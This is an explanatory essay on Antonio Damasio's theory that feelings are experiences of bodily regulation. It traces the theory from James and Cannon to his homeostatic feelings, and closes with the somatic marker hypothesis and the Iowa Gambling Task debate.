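# Damasio's theory of feelings, and whether feeling is distinct from thinking

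## Emotion, feeling and bodily regulation before Damasio

Antonio Damasio is a Portuguese neurologist and neuroscientist who has argued since the 1990s that feelings are mental experiences of the body as it regulates itself. He holds that feelings guide decisions and that the simplest of them, such as hunger, thirst and pain, are the basis of consciousness. The theory has a precursor in nineteenth-century psychology. An obvious difficulty for it is that an experience of the body seems to be a way of knowing about the body, and most people would count knowing as thinking.

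A woman lying in bed at night hears a noise downstairs. Her heart speeds up, her muscles tighten and she holds her breath. She feels afraid and thinks there is a burglar. The bodily changes, the feeling and the thought don't always occur together, though ordinary speech treats them as one event, a fright. A police officer waiting in the kitchen may have the same thought calmly. When the woman goes down and finds the cat, she immediately stops thinking there is a burglar, but her heart keeps pounding and she stays somewhat afraid for another minute.

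The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides such an episode into more parts, adding the facial expression, the urge to flee and the narrowing of attention. Theorists disagree about which parts are essential. Most philosophers call the whole episode an emotion, but Damasio uses "emotion" for the bodily response and "feeling" for the conscious experience of it.

### Regulating the body and sensing it

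A living body has to keep its temperature, water, blood sugar and much else within ranges that sustain life. Physiologists call this homeostasis. Blood sugar is an important example because the brain runs almost entirely on glucose and accounts for about a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. *Glucose as fuel for HPA axis regulation* explains that the brain can store very little glucose.

A healthy fasting blood sugar level is around 5 millimoles per litre. When the level drops below 4.5, the pancreas releases less insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Below about 3.8, according to *Challenges in Modelling Hypoglycaemia-Associated Autonomic Failure*, it releases glucagon, which makes the liver produce more sugar, and the adrenal glands release adrenaline. The person doesn't need to notice any of this for it to happen. Verhulst, Fabricius and colleagues (2022), in *Glycaemic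 thresholds for counterregulatory hormone and symptom responses to hypoglycaemia*, pooled 63 papers on experiments in which researchers infused volunteers with insulin, lowered their blood sugar in steps, and at each step measured hormones and asked about symptoms. In people without diabetes, the median threshold was 3.8 for adrenaline and 3.4 for sweating, trembling, palpitations and anxiety, so the correction was typically under way before the volunteers felt these symptoms.

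Hunger also leads to a correction, because it makes people eat, but it is only loosely tied to blood sugar. *Postprandial Glucose Level Decreases and Appetite in Adults Without Diabetes* (Yao, Edney and colleagues, 2026) followed 895 adults in Singapore who wore glucose sensors for nine days, without seeing the readings, and rated their hunger on their phones up to six times a day. After 54 percent of 7,650 meals, glucose dipped below its pre-meal level within two to three hours, and people ate again about 27 minutes sooner after those meals than after the others. But for every 10 percent that glucose dipped, hunger was less than a tenth of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 6. After 96 percent of meals, glucose never fell below 3.9 mmol/L, so everyday hunger mostly comes before glucose is low enough to trigger an emergency response from glucagon and adrenaline. Habitual mealtimes are also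 a major drive to eat, according to the entry on interoception in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Any theory that treats hunger as a report on the state of the body has to account for this evidence.

Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal state, conscious or not. Exteroception is the sensing of the outside world by sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the term "interoceptive" at the start of the twentieth century for signals from organs such as the heart and gut. Most researchers now use "interoception" to cover all signals from inside the body and the brain's interpretation of them. Most of this processing never reaches consciousness. In the blood sugar case, sensing the fall is interoception, the hormonal correction is homeostasis, and the hunger is a feeling.

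### Representation, objects and valence

A mental representation is something in a mind or brain that stands for something else, called its content. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, stresses that a theory of representation must allow for error. The woman in bed makes such an error, because her thought has a burglar as its content and there is only a cat. Correlation alone does not seem to be enough for representation. The rings in a tree stump match the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them, which is why many philosophers hold that a representation needs some user inside the system.

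The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes it as the thing that has causal powers and produces behaviour. Vehicle and content can differ completely. The vehicle of the burglar thought is presumably a pattern of activity in neurons, but the thought is not about neurons. So a mental state may consist of something bodily without being about the body, which is important for understanding feelings.

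The intentional object of a mental state is what the state is about. The woman's fear is about the burglar and does not seem to be about her heart. Since the philosopher Anthony Kenny's work in 1963, many writers have distinguished this particular object from the formal object, which is the property that an emotion (in the whole-episode sense) implicitly ascribes to the particular object. The formal object of fear is danger, so her fear fits the situation only if what she fears is dangerous, and the cat is not dangerous.

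Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Hunger is unpleasant and relief is pleasant, but a laboratory reading of 3.4 has no valence, even when it is bad news.

### James: the feeling of bodily changes

In 1884 the American philosopher and psychologist William James argued that the woman who hears the noise is afraid because she trembles, reversing the common-sense view that she trembles because she is afraid. He wrote in *What is an Emotion?* that perception sets off the bodily changes directly, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". James's "emotion" is thus closer to Damasio's "feeling". He restricted the claim to what he called the standard emotions, such as fear, rage and grief, which come with an obvious bodily disturbance, and mostly set aside quieter pleasures like that of solving a problem.

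James's central argument was a thought experiment in which one imagines a strong emotion and then removes every bodily feeling that belongs to it. For rage, these include the heat in the chest, the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the impulse to act. James found that only a "cold and neutral state of intellectual perception" remained, in this case the judgment that certain people deserve punishment. Some of the people he asked reported a different result. Others protested that they could not see a funny thing without wanting to laugh. He replied that they did not have to suppress the urge, only to say what would be left if the laughter were gone.

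James's argument is only as reliable as the introspection behind it, and it proves less than he wanted. If no emotion survives the loss of the bodily feelings, then those feelings are necessary for emotion, but emotion may involve more than them. Someone could equally remove from anger any sense that somebody has done wrong, and ask whether the heat and clenched teeth that remain are still anger.

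James also supported his theory with observations. He noted that a person who sees a dark shape move in the woods catches their breath before any definite idea of danger can form. A friend who suffered attacks of morbid dread told him that the dread seemed to leave as soon as he managed to breathe deeply and stand straight. James quoted a woman who could feel warmth on her cold feet and recognise the taste of her food but got no pleasure from either, so she had sensation without valence. She had also lost the inner sensation of breathing. Her account fits the theory, but we can't tell from a single report which loss caused the other.

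James also said his theory would fall if a patient with no bodily sensation still recognised the familiar emotions in himself. Adolf Strümpell, a German physician, had already described a fifteen-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had no sensation except through one eye and one ear, yet showed shame, grief, anger and fear. James answered that nobody had asked the boy what he felt, and that outward signs do not prove an inner state.

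James seems to distinguish firmly between feeling and thinking. He says that without the bodily changes we might see the bear and judge it best to run, but we could not feel afraid. His account of the brain makes this distinction less secure. In that account, the cortex registers the bear and then registers the changes in muscle, skin and viscera (the internal organs) in the same way, and nothing else is needed. This makes fear a perception like any other, with the body as its object, and James did not take the question further.

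### Cannon's objections

The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory in 1885, based on the blood vessels alone, and for decades psychologists taught the "James-Lange theory" as more or less established. Criticism by the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon then displaced it from most textbooks. His paper *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions* (1927) raised five objections, all aimed chiefly at the role of the viscera, to which James had attributed the largest share of the felt emotion.

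One came from surgery. Sherrington had cut the nerves connecting dogs' brains to their hearts, lungs, stomachs and other organs, and the dogs still displayed anger, joy, disgust and fear. Cannon and two colleagues had removed from cats the whole sympathetic nervous system, which drives the organs during great excitement. The cats still hissed, growled and bared their teeth at a barking dog, and only their hair failed to stand up. This is striking evidence about behaviour but much weaker evidence about feeling, and Cannon granted that there was "no real basis for either affirming or denying" that the animals felt anything. The same doubt applies to Strümpell's apprentice, although he, unlike the animals, could have been asked what he felt.

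Cannon also argued that the viscera are too insensitive to account for the richness of emotional life. Nerves to the internal organs may contain only one sensory fibre for every ten outgoing ones, and surgeons had found they could cut, crush or burn the gut of a conscious patient without causing discomfort.

The Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón injected many people with adrenaline, which produces many of the bodily changes of strong emotion. They reported palpitations, trembling and a tight throat, and some said they felt "as if afraid" while remaining calm. A smaller number felt real emotion, usually sorrow, and some of them did so only when Marañón had first talked with them about their sick children or dead parents. James could have replied that an injection reproduces only part of the bodily pattern. But the effect of these conversations suggests that a person's thoughts contribute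 something to emotion that the bodily effects of adrenaline do not.

Damasio most needed to answer the other two objections, because both threaten any theory in which feelings are built from bodily states.

Cannon argued that visceral changes are too similar across emotions to account for the differences between them. The sympathetic system acts more or less as a unit, so the heart races, the pupils widen and the liver releases sugar in both fear and rage. Much the same happens in fever, cold, suffocation and low blood sugar. If an emotion were the feeling of these changes, fear and rage should feel the same, and low blood sugar should feel like both. Cannon thought this was plainly false. His claim about low blood sugar is less certain than he supposed, since Verhulst and colleagues list anxiety among its standard symptoms. But that anxiety is not about a burglar, as the fear of the woman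 in bed is, and it does not help distinguish fear from rage. Whether each emotion has its own bodily signature remains unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Visceral changes are also too slow for feelings to be perceptions of them. Smooth muscle, which makes up most internal organs, takes between a quarter of a second and nearly a second to begin contracting after a stimulus. A salivary gland takes two to four seconds to respond, and the glands of the stomach take about six minutes. Cannon added the time that nerve impulses need to travel to the organs and back. Yet people shown pictures of men and women often had an emotional reaction within 0.8 seconds.

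Cannon himself proposed that the emotional quality comes from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, which signals the body and the cortex at about the same time. On this view, the bodily upheaval accompanies the feeling but does not cause it. He wrote that the internal organs work to keep the inner life steady whatever happens outside, not to add flavour to experience.

### Damasio and the two questions

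Damasio agrees with James on the main point and makes Cannon's "inner life" central to it, holding that we feel the regulation of the body. *Body in Mind* (Vršič, 2023) describes his position as an elaboration of James's, with the criticism that James gave too little weight to the evaluation of the situation. Damasio answers the problem of speed directly with the "as-if body loop", in which the brain simulates a bodily state without waiting for the body to enter it. He can answer the problem of sameness by saying that the body includes muscles, posture and the chemistry of the blood as well as the viscera, and so has room for many more patterns. James had said something similar. Experiments are needed to determine whether these replies work.

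Damasio earned medical and doctoral degrees in Lisbon, worked at the University of Iowa from 1975 to 2005, and then moved to the University of Southern California, where he directs the Brain and Creativity Institute. USC Dornsife's *Antonio Damasio* (2026) lists the books in which he has developed the theory. *Descartes' Error* (1994) argued that emotion takes part in reasoning. *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) extended the idea to consciousness, and *Looking for Spinoza* (2003) worked out the distinction between emotion and feeling. *Self Comes to Mind* (2010) covered how brains construct a conscious self, *The Strange Order of Things* (2018) covered feeling and the origins of culture, and *Feeling & Knowing* (2021) returned to consciousness. *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* came out in the United States in September 2026, after French, Portuguese and Spanish translations.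 In an interview that month, Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio said he had long linked consciousness to feelings but now understood the mechanism more clearly.

Some doubt that James would have welcomed the revival. According to Reisenzein (2014), the philosopher John Deigh argues that James wanted to get rid of older philosophical theories in which emotions represent things and motivate action, but that Damasio and others give bodily feelings those same roles.

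That leaves the questions of what a feeling is and whether it differs in kind from a thought. Damasio is sure that it does, and holds that if feelings were merely clusters of thoughts on certain themes, nothing would distinguish them from other thoughts. But in the same passage, which Vršič quotes, he says the essence of feelings is "the thoughts that represent the body involved in a reactive process". Read literally, this makes a feeling a kind of thought about the body.

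## How Damasio defines emotion and feeling

Damasio gives "emotion" and "feeling" narrower meanings than most people do. He admitted in a footnote in *Descartes' Error* that his definitions were "not orthodox", and he has adjusted them several times since. His most exact definitions are in a glossary he published with a colleague in 2013.

Damasio defines emotions as one kind of action program, a set of innate bodily responses that serves to maintain or restore homeostasis after a change inside or outside the organism. Drives are the action programs that serve basic needs, and they include hunger, thirst, libido, play, care for offspring and attachment to a mate. Emotions respond mostly to external things that a person perceives or remembers. Damasio's examples are disgust, fear, anger, sadness, joy, shame, contempt, pride, compassion and admiration. The boundary between drives and emotions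 is loose, since events inside the body, such as a heart attack or a lack of air, can also cause fear.

Feelings are "the mental experiences that accompany body states". English uses the word "fear" for both an emotion and a feeling. For the woman who heard a noise downstairs, the pounding heart is part of the emotion, and her experience of it is the feeling.

In the glossary, Damasio generally doesn't count the experience of sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touches as a feeling, though these often cause emotions. He also excludes "feeling" in the sense of thinking or intuiting, as when somebody feels that a plan will fail. Excluding that sense removes an ambiguity, but it can't show that experiencing the body is different from thinking, because a definition only fixes what a word refers to.

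The action programs that Damasio calls emotions change cognition as well as organs and muscles, for example by focusing attention and favouring certain ideas. In 1994 he went further and defined emotion as "a mental evaluative process, simple or complex" combined with the responses to it. By 2013 his definition no longer mentioned evaluation. Mosca (2000), in *A Review Essay on Antonio Damasio's The Feeling of What Happens*, had already complained that the 1999 book treated the representation of the object as a mere stimulus. Mosca asked how anyone could feel grief or shame without evaluating what they were grieving or ashamed about, but conceded that the brain may link evaluations to emotional responses only by association.

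Stroke patients provide some evidence that emotions run automatically. Damasio describes patients in whom a stroke has destroyed the motor cortex on the left side of the brain. They can't move the right side of the face on command, so the mouth pulls to one side when they try to show their teeth. But when a joke makes them laugh, both sides move normally. After a stroke in the left anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the brain, patients can move the face symmetrically at will but have a lopsided smile when something is funny. The brain evidently uses different routes to control the same muscles in emotion and in voluntary movement.

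### From a stimulus to a feeling

Thirst begins with a change in the blood. When someone walks for hours in the heat without drinking, they lose water and the salts in their blood become more concentrated. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) describes a small brain structure, the subfornical organ, that is in direct contact with the blood. It detects the salt level and signals to the hypothalamus, which regulates the kidneys. As part of the action program for thirst, the kidneys let less water through, the mouth goes dry, and the person becomes tired and irritable. The interoceptive system senses this new state of the body, and the brain forms a body map, a pattern of neural activity that corresponds to it. If the person consciously experiences the state, they feel thirsty. After they drink, the map changes again and the program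 stops.

In this sequence the interoceptive system first detects the shortage and later registers the effects of the response. So thirst is at least partly an experience of the response, such as the dry mouth. Damasio hasn't always kept to this order. Singer and Damasio write that the disturbance in the blood itself becomes the felt thirst, which would mean that thirst reflects the need for water more directly.

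When a person sees a bear, the first step is exteroceptive. The brain forms a visual map of the animal, and structures such as the amygdala, a cluster of neurons deep in each side of the brain, set off the action program for fear. The heart and breathing speed up, the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, blood flow shifts, sensitivity to pain falls and attention fixes on the bear. The rest of the sequence is the same as for thirst. The interoceptive system senses the changes in the body, the brain maps them, and the person may feel afraid.

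An emotion can also begin with a thought. A person who hears that an acquaintance has died may turn pale, and their heart may pound and their gut contract. Damasio explains that networks in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond to the thought because past experience has paired similar situations with certain emotions. These networks activate the amygdala and the anterior cingulate, which produce the bodily response. He calls such learned reactions secondary emotions and innate ones, such as being startled by a scream from behind, primary emotions. Patients with prefrontal damage still have primary emotions but lack many secondary ones. This observation led to his somatic marker hypothesis.

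The body map in the bear example does not represent the bear. In 1994 Damasio addressed this by proposing that to feel an emotion is to experience the bodily changes alongside the images that started them. The two images combine without blending, which explains how a person can feel gloomy while thinking about things that are not sad. To explain how the fear is connected with the bear and not with the tree next to it, he proposed that a third group of neurons receives signals from both maps and preserves the order in which they became active. This mechanism can make false connections, and he attributes superstitions and phobias to them.

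The 1994 account added a change in the pace of thinking. In elation, images come quickly and in great variety, while in sadness they come slowly and tend to repeat. A feeling of emotion therefore included an image of the body, thoughts about the emotion's cause, and a style of thought. Damasio called feelings "just as cognitive as other percepts". This claim is about cognition in the broad sense, which includes all perception, rather than about reasoning with concepts.

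### The body loop and the as-if body loop

Damasio calls the route from the brain to the body and back the body loop. *Minding the body* (Damasio and Damasio, 2006), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Hanna Damasio, points out that the loop's information must be accurate and up to date because the brain uses it to regulate the body. In the as-if body loop, the brain regions that trigger an emotion bypass the body and signal directly to the regions that map it, which then form the map that the emotion would have produced. The person feels as if their body had changed, either before it does or without it ever doing so. In Scientific American's *Feeling Our Emotions*, Damasio gives the example of feeling sympathy for a sick person, when we re-create some of that person's pain internally.

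This answers Cannon's objection that the viscera are too slow to produce feelings, because a signal from the amygdala to the insula, a part of the cortex that maps the body, travels only within the brain. Damasio introduced the idea to answer a related criticism of James, that emotions do not always need the body as their "theater". He mentioned avoiding a slow process as one of its advantages.

The shortcut depends on learning. A child's body has to go through the full response to something repeatedly before the brain associates that thing with the resulting body map. After that, the sight or thought of it can evoke the map without the bodily response. The as-if loop therefore can't speed up a feeling someone has for the first time. This hardly matters for Cannon's example of quick reactions to pictures of men and women, since adults have already seen many of both.

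Damasio and Damasio offer several reasons to believe the loop exists. The necessary connections exist between the triggering regions and the mapping regions. The brain also does something similar with eye movements, where motor regions send visual regions advance information about the next movement so that the scene does not blur. And Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues, using electrodes in monkeys' brains, found "mirror neurons" in regions that control the hand and mouth. These neurons became active when a motionless monkey watched an investigator move his hand or mouth.

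This evidence makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that it produces feelings. The monkeys were watching movements, not having emotions, and they couldn't report what they felt. Damasio and Damasio argue by analogy that a brain that can simulate someone else's bodily state should be able to simulate its own more easily.

The as-if loop also creates a difficulty for Damasio, because if the brain can produce feelings without the body, perhaps it always does. The brain region that makes the heart race would also send a copy of the command to the regions that map the body, and the racing heart itself would contribute nothing to the feeling. Cannon proposed something similar about the thalamus. Damasio replies that much of an emotional response is chemical, and that the effects of hormones depend on local conditions in the body that the brain can't predict. Feelings that came only from the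 as-if loop would be a fixed set of "rebroadcasts", without the constant small variations of real ones. He also doubts that simulated feelings feel the same as those that come from the body.

His reply depends on his claim that feelings track these small variations, which he doesn't measure. Having two loops also makes the theory harder to refute, because the body loop can explain fear when the body changes and the as-if loop can explain it when the body doesn't. A patient who still felt fear after losing all sensation from the body would be a problem for James but not for Damasio, while a patient who felt fear without any of the brain regions that map the body would be a problem for both.

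The as-if loop is much less useful for drives than for emotions. Damasio and Damasio say that a simulated body state does not have to be accurate, as long as it is clear which emotion it belongs to. But thirst is useful only if it corresponds to a real need for water, and a simulated feeling of having drunk enough could be dangerous.

### What a feeling adds to a body map

Many body maps never produce a feeling. The brain adjusts heart rate, hormones and immune responses without the person noticing. When blood sugar falls, for instance, adrenaline usually rises before any symptoms appear. A map can start a correction and end it once the body is back in balance. Damasio thinks such maps may have evolved before feelings did.

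Mapping alone does not make a feeling. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio called equating a map with a feeling "falsely satisfactory" because it doesn't explain how the map becomes part of a particular self's experience. In 2013 he said that other likely conditions were the intensity of the bodily change and how awake the person is, and that scientists had not yet identified all the conditions.

He is more definite about what feelings are for. Bodily states are good or bad for survival, and feelings have a corresponding valence, so pain and pleasure force the organism to attend to its condition. In Singer and Damasio's example, a patient with an infection feels ill for as long as it lasts, and worse when it is more severe, and so takes protective measures. Feelings also help the organism learn what caused a disturbance and anticipate the next one. When someone skips lunch, adrenaline and glucagon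 can raise their blood sugar, but feeling shaky can also lead them to pack a sandwich the next day.

These are good reasons for information about the body to reach the systems for attention, learning and planning, but they don't explain why anyone has to feel it. An unfelt body map could in principle direct attention and improve learning, and Damasio himself says some aspects of decision-making can happen unconsciously. He presents the benefit of feeling as a hypothesis about evolution, and his argument doesn't support a stronger claim.

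### From background feelings to homeostatic feelings

In 1994 Damasio distinguished feelings of basic emotions such as sadness, feelings of subtler variants such as melancholy, and background feelings. A background feeling is the experience of the body between emotions, "the feeling of life itself", and is rarely very pleasant or unpleasant. People hardly notice it, but it lets them answer immediately when asked how they feel. Damasio suspected that background feelings evolved first.

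Damasio's evidence for the importance of background feelings came from anosognosia, a condition in which patients, usually after a stroke, don't realise that they are ill. Some are paralysed in the left arm and leg but don't recognise it, and show little concern when doctors point it out. Damasio thinks that they no longer receive current information about their bodies and rely on an outdated image. But the damage involves several regions of the right hemisphere and the connections between them, so it is hard to tell how much of the condition comes from missing feelings rather than other losses.

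Damasio has since changed the idea's name and scope. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* (Lundh, 2025), a review of Damasio's 2021 book of nearly the same title, quotes his 2010 definition of "primordial feelings", which occur continuously in anyone who is awake and concern "nothing but sheer existence". According to Lundh, the 2021 book also counts hunger, thirst, pain, pleasure and tiredness as primordial. *I Feel Therefore I Am*, an excerpt from that book in Nautilus, describes primordial feelings as vague and diffuse, in contrast to "mature" feelings, which provide vivid images of organs such as the heart and gut.

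Damasio's current term is "homeostatic feelings". *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (Damasio and Damasio, 2024) includes hunger, thirst, pain, well-being, malaise and desire, as well as the faint feelings of breathing and body temperature. *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking* (Damasio and Damasio) adds the bare feeling of existing. Feelings of emotion, the main topic in 1994, are now secondary. Singer and Damasio treat them as patterned combinations of homeostatic changes, such as the faster heartbeat and greater demand for energy that contribute to the feeling of fear.

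Combining all these in one category leaves it unclear what a person feels when nothing in the body has departed from balance. Singer and Damasio say that homeostatic feelings arise when the body departs significantly from balance, for better or worse, but also that they form a continuous stream. Damasio's 1994 concept of background feeling covered periods of balance because it did not require a disturbance.

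### Whether a feeling can be unconscious

Damasio's 2013 definition makes every feeling a conscious experience, but in 1999 he thought some feelings were unconscious. Lundh quotes him as saying that there is "no evidence that we are conscious of all our feelings". Damasio gave the example of someone who suddenly notices that they are anxious or relaxed and realises that the feeling began earlier. He therefore distinguished having a feeling from knowing that one has it. In 2021, however, he wrote that all feelings are conscious, and Singer and Damasio describe homeostatic feelings as "spontaneously conscious".

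Lundh finds the older argument convincing and has trouble fitting the newer claim into the 2021 book. That book describes three stages of evolution, being, feeling and knowing, and seems to put conscious minds only in the third. If so, the first feelings can't have been conscious. Lundh suggests that consciousness of a feeling may have two aspects, the feeling itself and a view of it as something to reflect on. He also suspects that people use the word "consciousness" for several things.

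A person who notices their anxiety late may have had an unconscious feeling, as Damasio thought in 1999. They may instead have had only an unconscious body map, which gave rise to a feeling when they noticed the anxiety. Or they may have felt anxious all along without paying attention to it. Damasio's description of background feelings favours this last reading, since he says people are faintly aware of them even while attending to something else. On that reading, his 1999 and 2021 claims are compatible if "conscious" meant "noticed" in 1999 and "felt" in 2021.

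Singer and Damasio argue that homeostatic feelings have to be conscious because they could not otherwise guide adaptive responses. The Common Reader's *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* makes the same argument, saying that we would starve or freeze without conscious feelings. But unconscious body maps guide the release of adrenaline, so guidance does not always require consciousness. The argument is more plausible for flexible behaviour, such as looking for food in an unfamiliar town, but even there it shows at most that conscious feelings are useful.

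*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* defends a similar conclusion more directly, arguing that it is reasonable to ask why the brain doesn't process visual information without any inner feel, but "perverse" to ask the same about feelings. The second question is perverse if a feeling is by definition something felt, but that definition doesn't settle whether the bodily and neural processes that normally accompany hunger could occur in someone who feels nothing.

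### From feelings to a conscious mind

In Damasio's 1999 theory, as Mosca explains it, the brain maps objects, such as a bear, and also constantly maps the body. Damasio calls the maps of the body the proto-self. Encountering the bear changes the body and therefore the proto-self. Further maps represent this change together with the bear, which gives the organism a momentary sense of self that Damasio calls core consciousness. Mosca objected that Damasio's book made emotion and consciousness depend on each other, and so left it unclear why they were two things.

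Damasio and Damasio give a simpler version in 2024, in which consciousness begins with homeostatic feelings. Through these, an organism experiences that it is alive and doing well or badly. When it also forms images of its surroundings, the feelings and images together give it a perspective centred on the body it feels. A hungry person, for example, sees an apple from where their hungry body is. *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness* counts integrating feeling and perspective as a third process, alongside producing feelings and producing images. Singer and Damasio call the feelings the "feeling mind" and group perception, reflection and language as the "modern mind". The feeling mind provides subjectivity, but full consciousness needs both.

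Damasio told Nautilus that consciousness is about knowing that one is an individual. When asked about people who say that psychedelic drugs give them more consciousness while their sense of self dissolves, he answered that this was "just knowledge about the world". In his view, a mind could contain images and still not be conscious if nothing connected the images to a particular organism.

Lundh can't find a clear explanation of how that connection comes about. Damasio says that homeostatic feelings identify the mind with its body immediately, without reasoning. Lundh replies that people also know their bodies from the outside, for example in a mirror, and suggests that experiencing a body as one's own may require this perspective too. A more basic problem is that if homeostatic feelings are conscious from the start, combining them with images may explain how consciousness acquires a point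 of view, but not why there is consciousness at all. Damasio looks for that explanation in the nerves that sense the body's interior, where he believes body and nervous system mix so closely that feelings are hybrids of the two.

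## How bodily markers are said to guide decisions

Damasio's claim that feelings guide decisions grew out of his work with patients who could reason well but made bad decisions. They had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The best known, an accountant Damasio calls Elliot, lost this region on both sides at 35 because of a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Afterwards he lost his job because he was late and disorganised. He lost his savings in an ill-judged business partnership, and his marriage ended. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing seating plans and menus and driving to each place to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

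Yet Elliot did well on tests of intelligence, memory and social knowledge. In *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol describe problems that Damasio and Jeffrey Saver gave him in 1991. Asked how he would get a friend to watch a different television programme, he came up with more solutions than healthy people did, including getting rid of the television. He also thought of more consequences than they did when considering temptations such as keeping a bank teller's overpayment, and his reasoning about moral dilemmas was as good as other adults'.

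Elliot seemed to lack emotion, and Damasio reported a "general lack of feeling" in him. Damasio also showed pictures of car crashes and nudes to patients with similar damage, and they didn't show the slight sweating that healthy people do. He inferred that the loss of emotion caused the bad decisions. These observations alone don't establish that, since a large injury can destroy several abilities at once. The patients also still had some emotional response, because the sweating returned when they described the pictures aloud.

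### From a bad experience to a warning

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance who never pays it back. She is upset, and her brain links this kind of situation to her bodily response. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the thought of agreeing brings back part of that response, either in her body or through the as-if loop. This unpleasant state is the somatic marker, and it makes her less likely to agree. Damasio compares a negative marker to an alarm bell and a positive one to a "beacon of incentive". He thinks the ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects the situation with the response, so people with damage there should keep their knowledge but lose the warning.

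Damasio thinks markers assist reasoning rather than replace it. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence explain in *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006) that, in his account, markers remove unpromising options early and help keep attention on promising ones, which leaves fewer to analyse in detail. Someone without markers has to work out the advantages and disadvantages of every option. In a complicated situation, this may lead to endless deliberation, like Elliot's over restaurants, or to a choice that other people would reject immediately. Damasio adds that a marker can influence a person who doesn't notice it.

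### The Iowa Gambling Task

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game that imitates such decisions in the laboratory. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. Players know that some decks are worse than others and that they should avoid the worst ones. They don't know how large the penalties are, when they will come, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

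| Deck | Gain per card | Gain per ten cards | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B therefore cost an average of $25 per card, while C and D earn $25. A player who drew all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the original loan. But the bad decks look better at first. Someone who draws five cards from B without drawing a penalty is $500 ahead, and would have won only $250 from D.

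Six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex played the game, along with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. Elliot played several times without improving. Bechara and colleagues described the patients as having "myopia for the future". To test whether the patients were instead unusually attracted to rewards or indifferent to penalties, the Iowa group later tried a version in which the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger delayed rewards. The patients did badly at this too, which makes both explanations unlikely.

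To look for markers, the group measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity. Conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system activates the sweat glands. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. Both groups responded after wins and losses. The healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they drew a card, and more strongly before drawing from a bad deck. The patients did not develop these anticipatory responses.

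In 1997 the group interrupted ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards and asked what they thought was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about which decks were good or bad from around card 50 and a clear idea from around card 80. Their anticipatory responses and their preference for the good decks started before the hunch. About three in ten of the healthy players never reached a clear idea but still played normally. Half of the patients reached a clear idea but still chose badly.

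Bechara and colleagues concluded that people can choose well before they know why their choices are good, and that having this knowledge does not guarantee good choices. This was the task's most striking result, but the study included only 16 people, and the second conclusion depended on about three patients.

### What the players knew

The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the Iowa group's open-ended questions had missed much of what the players knew. In 2004 they had 20 healthy people play the game and asked them detailed questions after every 20 cards. According to Dunn and colleagues, players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices, and they had some understanding after the first 20 cards. The players reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Another 20 people answered the original questions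 and played equally well, so the first group probably hadn't learned the game from the detailed questions.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the finding did not undermine their hypothesis. Its central claim, they argued, is that emotional signals assist thinking, whatever the player consciously knows about the decks. A player may also be conscious of a gut feeling without being conscious of the facts behind it. Finally, they asked why, if knowledge of the decks caused the sweating, the patients who had this knowledge did not sweat.

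The patients' case is the strongest part of the reply, but it has another explanation. The injury may have cut the link between knowledge and sweating even if sweating doesn't affect choice. The rest of the reply gives up an earlier claim about timing. The Iowa group had written in 1999 that unconscious biases guide behaviour "before conscious knowledge does", and Dunn and colleagues call the 2005 position a retreat. Without that claim, the hypothesis is harder to distinguish from the view that people work out which decks are bad and then become nervous about them.

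Bechara and colleagues also thought that markers explain why even healthy people don't always act on what they know. Maia and McClelland answered that people who do this may still be exploring the decks. A player who thinks deck B is bad after 30 cards might reasonably try it again to make sure.

There is also evidence that markers depend on deliberate thinking. Hinson and colleagues (2002) asked healthy people to remember a string of digits while playing a harder version of the game. This group played worse than people who only had to repeat digits from the screen, and their anticipatory sweat responses developed less well. This would be surprising if markers were a simple emotional system that works while reasoning is busy. The result suggests that players have to keep track of wins and losses before their bodies can respond to the right decks.

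### Why the patients play badly

Because decks A and B look better at first, players come to prefer them and then have to give up that preference. Psychologists call this reversal learning. Maia and McClelland suggested that the patients fail at this rather than at forming markers. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had already found that people with ventromedial damage struggle with reversals in a simpler task. In 2005 they rearranged the cards in the Iowa game so that the heavy losses in the bad decks came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. So they could apparently avoid the bad decks as long as they hadn't first learned to prefer them.

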